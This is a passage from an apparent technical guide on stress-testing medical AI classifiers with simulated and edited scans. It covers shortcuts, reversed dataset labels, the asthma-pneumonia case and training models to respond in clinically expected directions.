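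Two studies from June 2026 used a set of brain scans with simulated thinning of the cortex. Its creators started from 20 people's scans, moved the outer surface of the cortex inwards by known distances and used a learned generator to produce the new images. *Mitigating the Impact of MR Sequence Parameters* (Blattner, Romascano and colleagues, 2026) used the set to test programs that measure cortical thickness. For these programs, 0.1 mm of thinning should lower the measurement by 0.1 mm, so the ideal dose-response slope is exactly 1. For a disease classifier, clinicians usually know only whether the slope should be positive or negative.

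The main series thinned the cortex by up to 0.1 mm, about a tenth of the width of a voxel (a three-dimensional pixel). The researchers' retrained network underestimated the thinning only slightly and did better than two widely used programs, FreeSurfer and SynthSeg. They excluded a series with larger steps from the main analysis because some parts of the cortex were thinner than the amount to be removed.

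They also tested invariance on real images by scanning three volunteers repeatedly with different machine settings. Before retraining, the measured thickness fell as the contrast between grey and white matter increased. Afterwards this trend almost disappeared. The group's earlier work found that contrast can shift a measurement by 0.1 to 0.2 mm, at least as much as the largest thinning in the main series. The simulated scans all had the same contrast, so a program could do well on them and still mistake a change of scanner settings for disease.

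In *Fast surface reconstruction of human brain MRI*, Mello, McKinley and colleagues (2026) call the thinned surfaces a controlled reference rather than anatomical truth. They could not test one network, QuickNAT, because it needs scans that include the skull and the simulated scans did not.

It is also useful to know where nothing changed. *An evaluation of image-based and statistical techniques for harmonizing brain volume measurements* reports a test of three methods that correct for differences between scanners. The researchers simulated tissue loss in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. All three methods preserved this loss, but NeuroCombat also produced volume changes of more than 6% in the cerebellum, where the researchers had removed no tissue.

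### A planted disease and a planted shortcut

Researchers can also build a shortcut into simulated data and check whether a network learns it. Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2023), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, created 2,002 brain MRI scans with a tool called SimBA. The tool bends a single template brain into different shapes, based on how 50 real brains differ, and does not simulate a scanner.

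The "disease" was a small deformation in one region on the left side of the brain. The shortcut was a deformation elsewhere, which the researchers gave to 70% of the diseased brains and 30% of the healthy ones. They made three versions of the same simulated people: one without the shortcut, one with it close to the diseased region, and one with it on the other side of the brain.

Networks trained without the shortcut had an accuracy of 84.8%. With the nearby shortcut, accuracy rose to 87.7%, although the disease was no easier to see. The gap in detection rate between brains with and without the deformation was 22 percentage points larger than in networks trained without the shortcut, and the gap in false alarms was 20 points larger. With the distant shortcut, the gaps grew by 17 and 12 points. Giving some training images more weight, to cancel the link between the shortcut and the disease,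 removed almost all of the difference.

Stanley and colleagues conclude that the networks likely used the shortcut. They compared groups of brains and networks trained on different versions, but their data would also allow a more direct test. A tester could give one network images of the same person with and without the second deformation. Any consistent rise in its output would come from the shortcut, because the images are otherwise identical. The tester could also vary the deformation's strength. *Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation* (2026) used SimBA to add a deformation at two average strengths, which could serve as two points on a dose-response curve.

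### The gap between simulated and real images

The main weakness of simulation is that a model may respond differently to simulated images because they look unlike its training data. If its output stays at 0.95 for every simulated heart, that may not reflect how it responds to wall thickness in patients.

Wiedeman and colleagues attribute much of the gap in mammography to the software that turns detector readings into a finished image. This software affects sharpness, contrast and background brightness, and manufacturers keep its details secret. The simulated lesions are also simpler than real ones, since T-SYNTH contains masses but not the calcium deposits that can be a sign of breast cancer.

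The tester should therefore first measure the model's accuracy on simulated images without varying the feature. Suppose a cancer detector has an AUROC of 0.90 on real mammograms. If its AUROC is 0.88 on simulated ones with a similar mix of lesions, it evidently works on them, and a flat response to lesion size would be a serious finding. If its AUROC is only 0.55, a flat response is hard to interpret. The mix of lesions has to be similar because large, dense masses could produce a high AUROC even in unrealistic images.

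This check is informative only for a model trained on real images. Sizikova and colleagues trained a network on 410 real mammograms and tested it on M-SYNTH. Its AUROCs were generally lower than those of the networks trained on simulated images, but it showed similar trends with mass size and density. This is encouraging, although almost any bright-spot detector would respond more to larger and denser masses. A subtler feature, such as the texture of heart muscle, would be a harder test.

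They also compared the mean, the variance and three other measures of the brightness distribution in real and simulated mammograms, and found reasonably good agreement. This is a weak check of realism, because shuffling a mammogram's pixels would leave all five measures unchanged.

Wiedeman and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that adding simulated images to real training images improved detection in real patients, so the two kinds of image must have something useful in common. But results varied considerably between runs, and a learned generator adjusted with just 16 real lesions helped more than T-SYNTH did. Controlling the lesion exactly apparently made the images somewhat less realistic.

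Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, avoided the gap by leaving about 45,000 real brain scans unaltered and choosing what the networks had to predict. For example, they trained a network to predict a measurement of one brain region, corrected so that only that region carried information about it. When they removed the region from the images, the predictions became almost useless, which confirmed that the network had relied on it. The design works well for checking heat maps, and two common types failed the check. However, it requires training a new network for each task, so it can't show how an existing hypertension model responds to a thicker wall.

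### What a simulated heart would require

There appears to be no published study that varies wall thickness in simulated hearts to test a disease classifier. Researchers do simulate echocardiograms, but mostly to train networks that track the muscle's movement. In *Estimation of Segmental Longitudinal Strain in Transesophageal Echocardiography by Deep Learning* (2025), the simulator calculates the echoes from many small reflectors that move with the muscle. *Anatomically Constrained Transformers for Echocardiogram Analysis* (2025) includes simulated videos with tracked points for following motion, but its classifier for amyloidosis, which thickens the heart wall, used data from 1,959 real echocardiograms. *ISIT-GEN* (2025) is a simulated trial of scans that show blood supply to the heart muscle, and it tests whether defects remain detectable across different scanners.

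For the hypertension model of Guo and colleagues, the tester would need a digital heart that beats realistically through 50 frames. Adding 3 mm of wall to every frame would be wrong, because muscle keeps roughly the same volume as it contracts. Suppose the cavity narrows from 50 to 30 mm across and the muscle's area in the slice stays constant. A wall 10 mm thick when the heart is full would then thicken to 13.7 mm at full contraction, and a 13 mm wall would thicken to 17.3 mm, so the difference between them would grow from 3 mm to 3.6 mm.

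As with edited scans, the tester should try both inward and outward thickening. The simulator would also have to reproduce moving blood, the texture of the muscle, the fat under the skin and the blurring from 8 mm slices. Blattner and colleagues used standard equations for the MRI signal to calculate brain scans from maps of tissue properties. A heart simulator could start from the same physics, but the heart, unlike the brain, moves during a scan.

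Checking accuracy on unaltered simulated scans is harder here than in mammography, because a digital breast can be labeled by whether it contains a mass, while a digital heart has no blood pressure to determine its label. The tester could copy the anatomy of several hundred real patients with known diagnoses, simulate a scan of each copy, and compare the model's AUROC on these scans with the 0.65 it achieved on real ones. Comparing the model's outputs on each patient's real and simulated scans would be more informative, because an AUROC of 0.65 is only 0.15 above chance. If the two outputs hardly agree, the tester should improve the simulator before changing wall thickness.

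## What failed and passed tests reveal

If a hypertension model's output falls when a tester edits a scan to thicken the heart wall, the error may lie in the model, the edit, the training labels or the cardiologist's expectation. The tester needs to know which before retraining or rejecting the model. A model that passes the test may still base most of its predictions on something other than wall thickness.

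### No response or the opposite response

An output that barely changes usually has different causes from one that moves in the wrong direction. The edit may have been too small, the output may already have been close to 0 or 1, or the model may rely on other features. None of these would normally make the output fall in most patients. If it does, the labels may be reversed, the expectation may not apply to these patients, or the edit may have changed something besides the wall. A shortcut can cause either a very small change or a change in the wrong direction.

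Before concluding that a model doesn't respond, the tester should check how precise the result is. Suppose thickening the wall raises the output by 0.002 on average. If the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.004 to 0.008, any average response to this edit is small. An interval from −0.09 to 0.09 is too wide to rule out a much larger average response in either direction.

Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, found that models predicting whether intensive care patients will die in hospital could barely respond to a dangerous change or respond in the wrong direction. They took records of survivors with healthy vital signs and made selected values dangerously abnormal. One network hardly responded to abnormal blood sugar. When the researchers lowered consciousness scores, its predicted risk dropped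 for the most severe cases, where it should have been highest.

They also looked at the network's internal activations. Most neurons barely reacted to blood sugar, so the network probably didn't detect the change, rather than detecting it and discarding it later. However, the altered patients were unusual. In many, a single vital sign stayed at a dangerous level for 48 hours while all the others remained healthy. Some of the responses may have been weak because the training data included few such patients.

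### Finding the cause of a failure

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The expectation is wrong for these patients | Compare patients who differ in wall thickness but are otherwise similar, and find out how treatment affected the labels |
| The edit changed too little | Measure the wall in the edited scan and try a larger change |
| The edit changed too much | Run the control edit, then repeat the test with a different editing method |
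| The output is close to 0 or 1, or a threshold hides the change | Compare log-odds instead of probabilities or labels |
| The model is weak | Measure its AUROC on new patients and test its response to other well-known signs |
| The model relies on a shortcut | Remove the heart from the images and see whether prediction still works |
| The model relies on other genuine signs | Change those signs, such as muscle texture, and leave the wall alone |
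| The labels or the preprocessing are faulty | Compare the number of cases with the dataset's documentation, and follow a few patients from the raw data to the model's input |

Checking the labels and preprocessing first makes sense because it takes little time and a fault there makes every other result hard to interpret.

Outputs close to 0 or 1 can hide a normal response. If a thicker wall adds 0.5 to the log-odds of hypertension in every patient, a prediction of 0.50 rises to 0.62, but a prediction of 0.99 rises only to 0.994. The second increase is about 30 times smaller, even though the two responses are the same on the log-odds scale.

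A threshold can even hide a response entirely. In one of the networks that Pias and colleagues tested, abnormally fast breathing raised the average predicted risk of death, as it should, but only to 0.05, far below the 0.22 threshold for a high-risk label. A test that counted labels would have found no response.

### Weak models, shortcuts and other signs

A model with an AUROC near 0.5 will probably respond weakly to everything, including the wall. If a model predicts well but does not respond to the wall, it must be using something else, and the tester needs to find out whether that is a shortcut or a real sign of disease.

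In *Detecting Spurious Correlations With Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems*, Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues (2021) propose removing the organ that should matter from the image. Their network for detecting pancreatic cancer in CT scans reached an AUROC of 0.95. A network trained and tested on the same scans with the pancreas blacked out reached 0.97. Another, given only image noise with no recognisable anatomy, reached 0.98.

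The held-out test set had only 17 patients, so the differences between these scores mean little. But a network that receives only noise should score about 0.5. The scans with cancer came from one public collection and those without it from another, so the networks could score well by telling the collections apart. The researchers suspect differences in scanners and image processing but could not identify the exact cause, partly because the public data lacked some scanner settings.

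For the hypertension model, the tester could train a new copy on scans with the heart blacked out. If the copy's AUROC is 0.64, compared with 0.65 for whole scans, the area outside the heart contains nearly as much usable information as the whole scan, and the original model may be relying on it. If the copy's AUROC is 0.52, the useful information is mostly in the heart. Training a new copy is better than giving blacked-out scans to the existing model, which might perform poorly just because it has never processed such images.

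The model could still be using a shortcut within the heart, since scanner noise covers the whole image. The tester can check whether the model uses muscle texture as a genuine sign by changing the texture alone and repeating the test on scans from a different scanner. A model that responds to texture but not wall thickness still fails the thickness test, but this is much less worrying than relying on scanner noise.

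### When asthma lowered the predicted risk

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that responded to asthma in the wrong direction, even though the response matched the data. In the 1990s, a large project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. One model, which produced readable rules, learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, although doctors would expect asthma to make pneumonia more dangerous.

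Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The model's predictions matched these outcomes, but the researchers needed to predict what would happen if these patients were sent home. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% would die without it. A prediction of 5% is accurate for past patients but dangerously low for deciding whom to send home.

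Whether the model is good therefore depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls it a good model for health insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it to make treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under usual care.

AUROC would not reveal the problem, even on new patients, if their hospitals also treated asthma patients aggressively. Comparing death rates in the records could mislead the tester by suggesting that the doctors' expectation was wrong. The tester also has to know how the patients were treated.

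The project's logistic regression had learned the same pattern, and the researchers assumed that its neural networks had too. On one dataset, the networks were much more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77. The researchers still decided not to use them on patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but nobody could tell what similar problems the networks might contain. For example, the networks might have learned a similar pattern for pregnant women, who might also have received unusually aggressive care.

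This caution seems justified. Caruana and colleagues later trained a more flexible but still readable model on data from the same project, covering 14,199 patients. It learned the asthma pattern again. It also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk, two patterns the original project had not noticed. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

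In a readable model, someone can set the weight for asthma to zero or a positive value. With a weight of zero, the model would pass a lenient directional test, because adding asthma would no longer lower the predicted risk, but it would still underestimate the danger of sending asthma patients home. A positive weight is safer, but experts would have to choose its size, since the records contain few asthma patients who went without intensive treatment.

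### Predictions that depend on doctors' decisions

Doctors' decisions can affect a model's inputs as well as its labels. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses an early version of a commercial model for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Its AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly below chance, when researchers counted only predictions made before there was evidence that doctors were planning treatment.

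The model may therefore have been picking up on doctors' suspicions. Yang and colleagues caution that excluding predictions also changes the mix of patients, so the difference doesn't measure exactly how much the model relied on doctors' actions. An updated version's AUROC fell much less in a similar check, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

Image models can have the same problem, as with the chest drains in X-rays. Treatment could also reverse the expected direction for wall thickness if a model predicted heart attacks instead of hypertension. If doctors treat patients with visibly thick walls more aggressively, those patients might have fewer heart attacks. A diagnosis of hypertension is less vulnerable because it stays in the patient's record after treatment, although treatment can thin the wall and weaken the association.

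### Diagnosing the failures in a heart disease study

The pilot study of CLINMT, Wu and colleagues' testing framework, offers good practice in this kind of diagnosis. The researchers trained three models on the records of 303 patients: a logistic regression, a random forest (which combines many decision trees) and a small neural network. All three had good AUROCs, but their predictions often violated the rules. The table shows the violation rates for the 61 test patients.

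| Change to the record | Expected output | Logistic regression (AUROC 0.871) | Random forest (0.900) | Neural network (0.849) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age +5 years | does not fall | 0.0% | 32.8% | 39.3% |
| Resting blood pressure +15 mmHg | does not fall | 67.2% | 31.1% | 49.2% |
| Cholesterol +30 mg/dl | does not fall | 80.3% | 45.9% | 29.5% |
| ST depression +1 | does not fall | 86.9% | 77.0% | 77.0% |
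| Sex swapped | stays the same | 86.9% | 63.9% | 27.9% |

The remaining explanations for the failed tests are the expectations, the data and what the models learned from the data, since the models aren't weak and changing a number in a table leaves no editing traces.

The rule that predictions should not depend on sex is probably wrong. Wu and colleagues include it as a fairness check, but heart disease is more common in men, so an accurate model may well give men and women different predictions.

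The logistic regression is the easiest model to examine because it has a single weight for each feature, so raising a feature moves the log-odds in the same direction for every patient. Wu and colleagues report negative weights for cholesterol and ST depression. The weight for blood pressure must also be negative, because otherwise the output could not have fallen when blood pressure rose. Raising any of these three features therefore moved the output in the wrong direction for every patient. The violation rates are below 100% only because falls smaller than the tolerance of 0.01 were not counted. When ST depression rose, 87% of patients counted as violations, but the output fell for the other 13% too.

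### The labels were probably reversed

Wu and colleagues report that 54.5% of the 303 patients had heart disease. The dataset's original documentation, *Heart Disease Databases* (Janosi, Steinbrunn and colleagues, 1988), lists 139 patients with heart disease (45.9%) and 164 without. The dataset's official page, *Heart Disease* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 1988), confirms that 0 means no disease and values from 1 to 4 mean disease.

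A widely used copy on Kaggle, a dataset-sharing website, has its labels reversed. In that copy, 165 of the 303 patients have the label 1, which is supposed to mean heart disease but actually means its absence. This is 54.5%, the share Wu and colleagues report. Reversing the original labels would give 54.1%, so the match suggests that they used this copy in particular.

Reversed labels would also explain the responses to ST depression. In this dataset, ST depression averages about 1.6 in people with heart disease and 0.6 in people without it. A model trained on reversed labels would learn that ST depression is a sign of health and still have a high AUROC.

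The error can easily go unnoticed. In a student report, *Predictive Data Analysis on Clinical Data Using Generalized Linear Models*, Jahangiri, Kanani Sarcheshmeh and Yang (2026) analysed a Kaggle version of the data and found that a larger share of women than men had heart disease. Doctors would expect the opposite, and reversed labels would produce this result, but the students took it at face value.

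The logistic regression's positive weight for age is not good evidence for or against reversed labels. Older people have heart disease more often, so one might expect reversed labels to make this weight negative. But the weight describes the effect of age when the other 12 features stay the same. Some of those features, such as maximum heart rate, also change with age, so age may add little new information, and the sign of its weight can then easily go either way. Jahangiri and colleagues dropped age from one of their models because it made no significant difference once the other features were included.

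They dropped ST depression from that model too, so its negative weight would not by itself show that the labels are reversed. But the reported share of healthy patients matches the faulty copy, and three models usually respond to ST depression in the wrong direction. Together, these are stronger evidence. This is still an inference, because Wu and colleagues could have trained on correct labels and misreported only the share of healthy patients, but then the negative weights would need another explanation.

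Flipping the labels and retraining the models would be a simple check. In the logistic regression, every weight would change sign and the AUROC would stay the same. The violation rates for blood pressure, cholesterol and ST depression would fall to zero, while some patients might break the age rule. The violation rate for sex would remain at 86.9%, because swapping sex would change the output by the same amount in the other direction. Reversed labels therefore can't explain the failure on the sex test, though an inappropriate rule can.

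If the labels were reversed, the directional tests revealed a serious fault in the data that AUROC had missed. But in that case, the violation rates are weak evidence of how often models trained on correct labels would break the rules.

### A planted error that left nothing to test

Wu and colleagues also planted a fault to see whether their tests would detect it. They made every resting blood pressure value negative in both the training and test data, then retrained the models. The AUROC changed by at most 0.007, but the recorded violation rate for blood pressure fell to zero, from between 31% and 67%.

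The zero does not mean that the models passed, because the framework excluded all 61 patients. A blood pressure of 130 had become −130, and adding 15 made it −115. The framework excludes any value below 80 as physiologically impossible. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that losing every test case is a warning sign. That is true, but a simple check for impossible values would give the same warning without a directional test.

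They nevertheless calculate a "sensitivity ratio", which is the change in the violation rate divided by the change in AUROC, both in percentage points. The ratio is 141 for the random forest, whose violation rate fell from 31.1% to a recorded zero while its AUROC changed by about 0.22 points, and 76 for the neural network.

The tests detected no violations in the corrupted models, and the numerator of each ratio is the original model's violation rate. The ratios therefore don't measure how well the tests detect faults. If the original random forest had obeyed the rule perfectly, its ratio would have been zero, even with the same planted fault. Wu and colleagues call the ratio an informal comparison and advise caution, but it is misleading even as a rough guide.

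The AUROC hardly changed because a logistic regression trained on negative blood pressures learns the opposite weight, and the two minus signs cancel out. Every patient gets the same prediction as before, so the predictions contain no fault that AUROC could have detected. If the tester had added 15 to the real blood pressure before the minus sign was applied, the violation rate would have stayed at 67.2%.

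A more realistic experiment would train a model on correct data and reverse the sign of the blood pressure input only when the model is in use. The model would then receive the wrong blood pressure for every patient, and a test that changed the original value would show that the model's response to blood pressure had reversed.

### What a pass leaves open

A model can pass a directional test and still depend mostly on a shortcut. Suppose a hypertension model adds 0.1 to the log-odds for each extra millimetre of wall thickness, and 2 if the scan has a certain hospital's marking. For a patient with a predicted probability of 0.40, thickening the wall by 3 mm raises the probability to 0.47. Adding the marking instead raises it to 0.83. The model passes the test for wall thickness in every patient, although the marking has a much larger effect.

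Real models show this mixture too. Most of the skin cancer classifiers that DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined responded to darker lesions as dermatologists would expect, but changes in the surrounding skin also affected their predictions. An invariance test could reveal such a problem, but only if someone thought to test that feature. The researchers on the pneumonia project worried that their neural networks might have similar problems that no one had thought to test for.

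A model's response can also be in the right direction but the wrong size. In the earlier example with Bayes' theorem, a thick wall should raise the probability of hypertension from about 27% to 63%. A model that raises it to 28% and one that raises it to 95% would both pass a test that checks only direction. The tester can judge the size of the response by comparing it with the trend in real patients.

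A pass also applies only to the range the tester covered. Both very low and very high blood pressure can be dangerous, so the risk of death should follow a U-shaped curve. In the study by Pias and colleagues, only one of three models responded to both ends of the range for systolic blood pressure. A test that only raised the pressure might have passed a model that did not respond to dangerously low values.

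A stricter test is worth the effort because a pass is stronger evidence when bad models rarely pass. As an invented example, suppose that half of all candidate models respond properly to the wall and that 95% of these pass. If 40% of the others also pass, perhaps because they react to traces of editing, a pass raises the probability that a model responds properly from 50% to about 70%. If a good control edit reduces those false passes to 10%, the probability rises to about 90%.

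### Could the model know better than the textbook?

One objection to directional tests is that a model could fail them because it has discovered something new. Researchers train networks on images partly in the hope of finding signs that doctors have missed, and a model that uses such a sign might respond correctly but not as a textbook predicts.

A directional test still allows a model to use additional signs, which weakens the objection. A model could learn that muscle texture reveals hypertension years before the wall thickens and still raise its output when the wall gets thicker. Even if it stopped responding to wall thickness because texture already provided the same information, it would contradict the textbook only if its output fell as the wall thickened.

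An opposite response could still be right, for example in a specialist clinic. But a known mechanism and genetic evidence link blood pressure to wall thickness, so an opposite response in a general population is much more likely to be a fault than a discovery. If an expectation rests on only a few small studies, an opposite response might be a reason to re-examine the evidence.

A real discovery should also pass checks that don't depend on the model. Researchers can measure the proposed sign directly, see whether it predicts the disease in patients from other hospitals, and look for a mechanism. The asthma pattern would have passed some of these checks, since asthma patients did die less often, but it reflected the treatment they received rather than the danger of asthma.

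A sensible policy is to investigate any unexpected response and avoid using the model on patients until someone has explained that response. This could delay the use of a model that is right, but researchers can still study the pattern it detected.

### Training a model to respond in the right direction

Developers can build the expected direction into the model instead of only testing for it. This is simplest when the feature is one of the model's inputs. In the pneumonia data, the predicted risk rose with age but appeared to drop above 100. Caruana and colleagues think the drop was probably not real, because the data included very few people that old. In the later presentation, Caruana proposes fixing it by enforcing monotonicity, which means the predicted risk can never fall as age increases.

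An image model has no input for wall thickness, only pixels, so developers can't impose the rule directly. They can instead add a penalty during training for each pair of original and edited scans that breaks it:

penalty = λ × max(0, f(x) + δ − f(φ(x)))

The symbols are the same as in the formula for a directional test, with δ as the minimum rise. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to ordinary prediction errors. If δ is 0.02 and the output falls from 0.40 to 0.37, the penalty is 0.05 × λ. If the output rises by at least 0.02, there is no penalty.

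Another option is to divide the task into two steps. One program measures the wall, and a simple model uses that measurement to produce an output that is guaranteed to change in the right direction. This makes the response easy to check, but the simple model cannot use any clinical sign that the first program doesn't measure.

Passing the same test is weaker evidence when a model has been trained to respond correctly. A model that does so without this training has probably learned something useful about the wall from real patients. If its developers penalised every wrong response to a certain kind of edit, a pass may show only that the training worked. The model could even have learned to raise its output whenever it detects traces of that editing method.

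The developers should therefore keep some tests out of training. If they trained the model with generated images, they could test it with simulated scans or with scans in which one patient's heart has been replaced with another's. They should also test it on new patients and include control edits to check whether the model responds to traces of editing. Testing a related feature that they did not train on, such as the size of the left atrium, would show whether the improvement extends beyond the wall.

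Forcing a direction can also hide the fault that caused the original failure. If the labels in the heart disease study were reversed, developers could still force the models to raise their outputs with blood pressure, cholesterol and ST depression. The models would then pass those three tests but would still learn to use the other features to classify sick patients as healthy.
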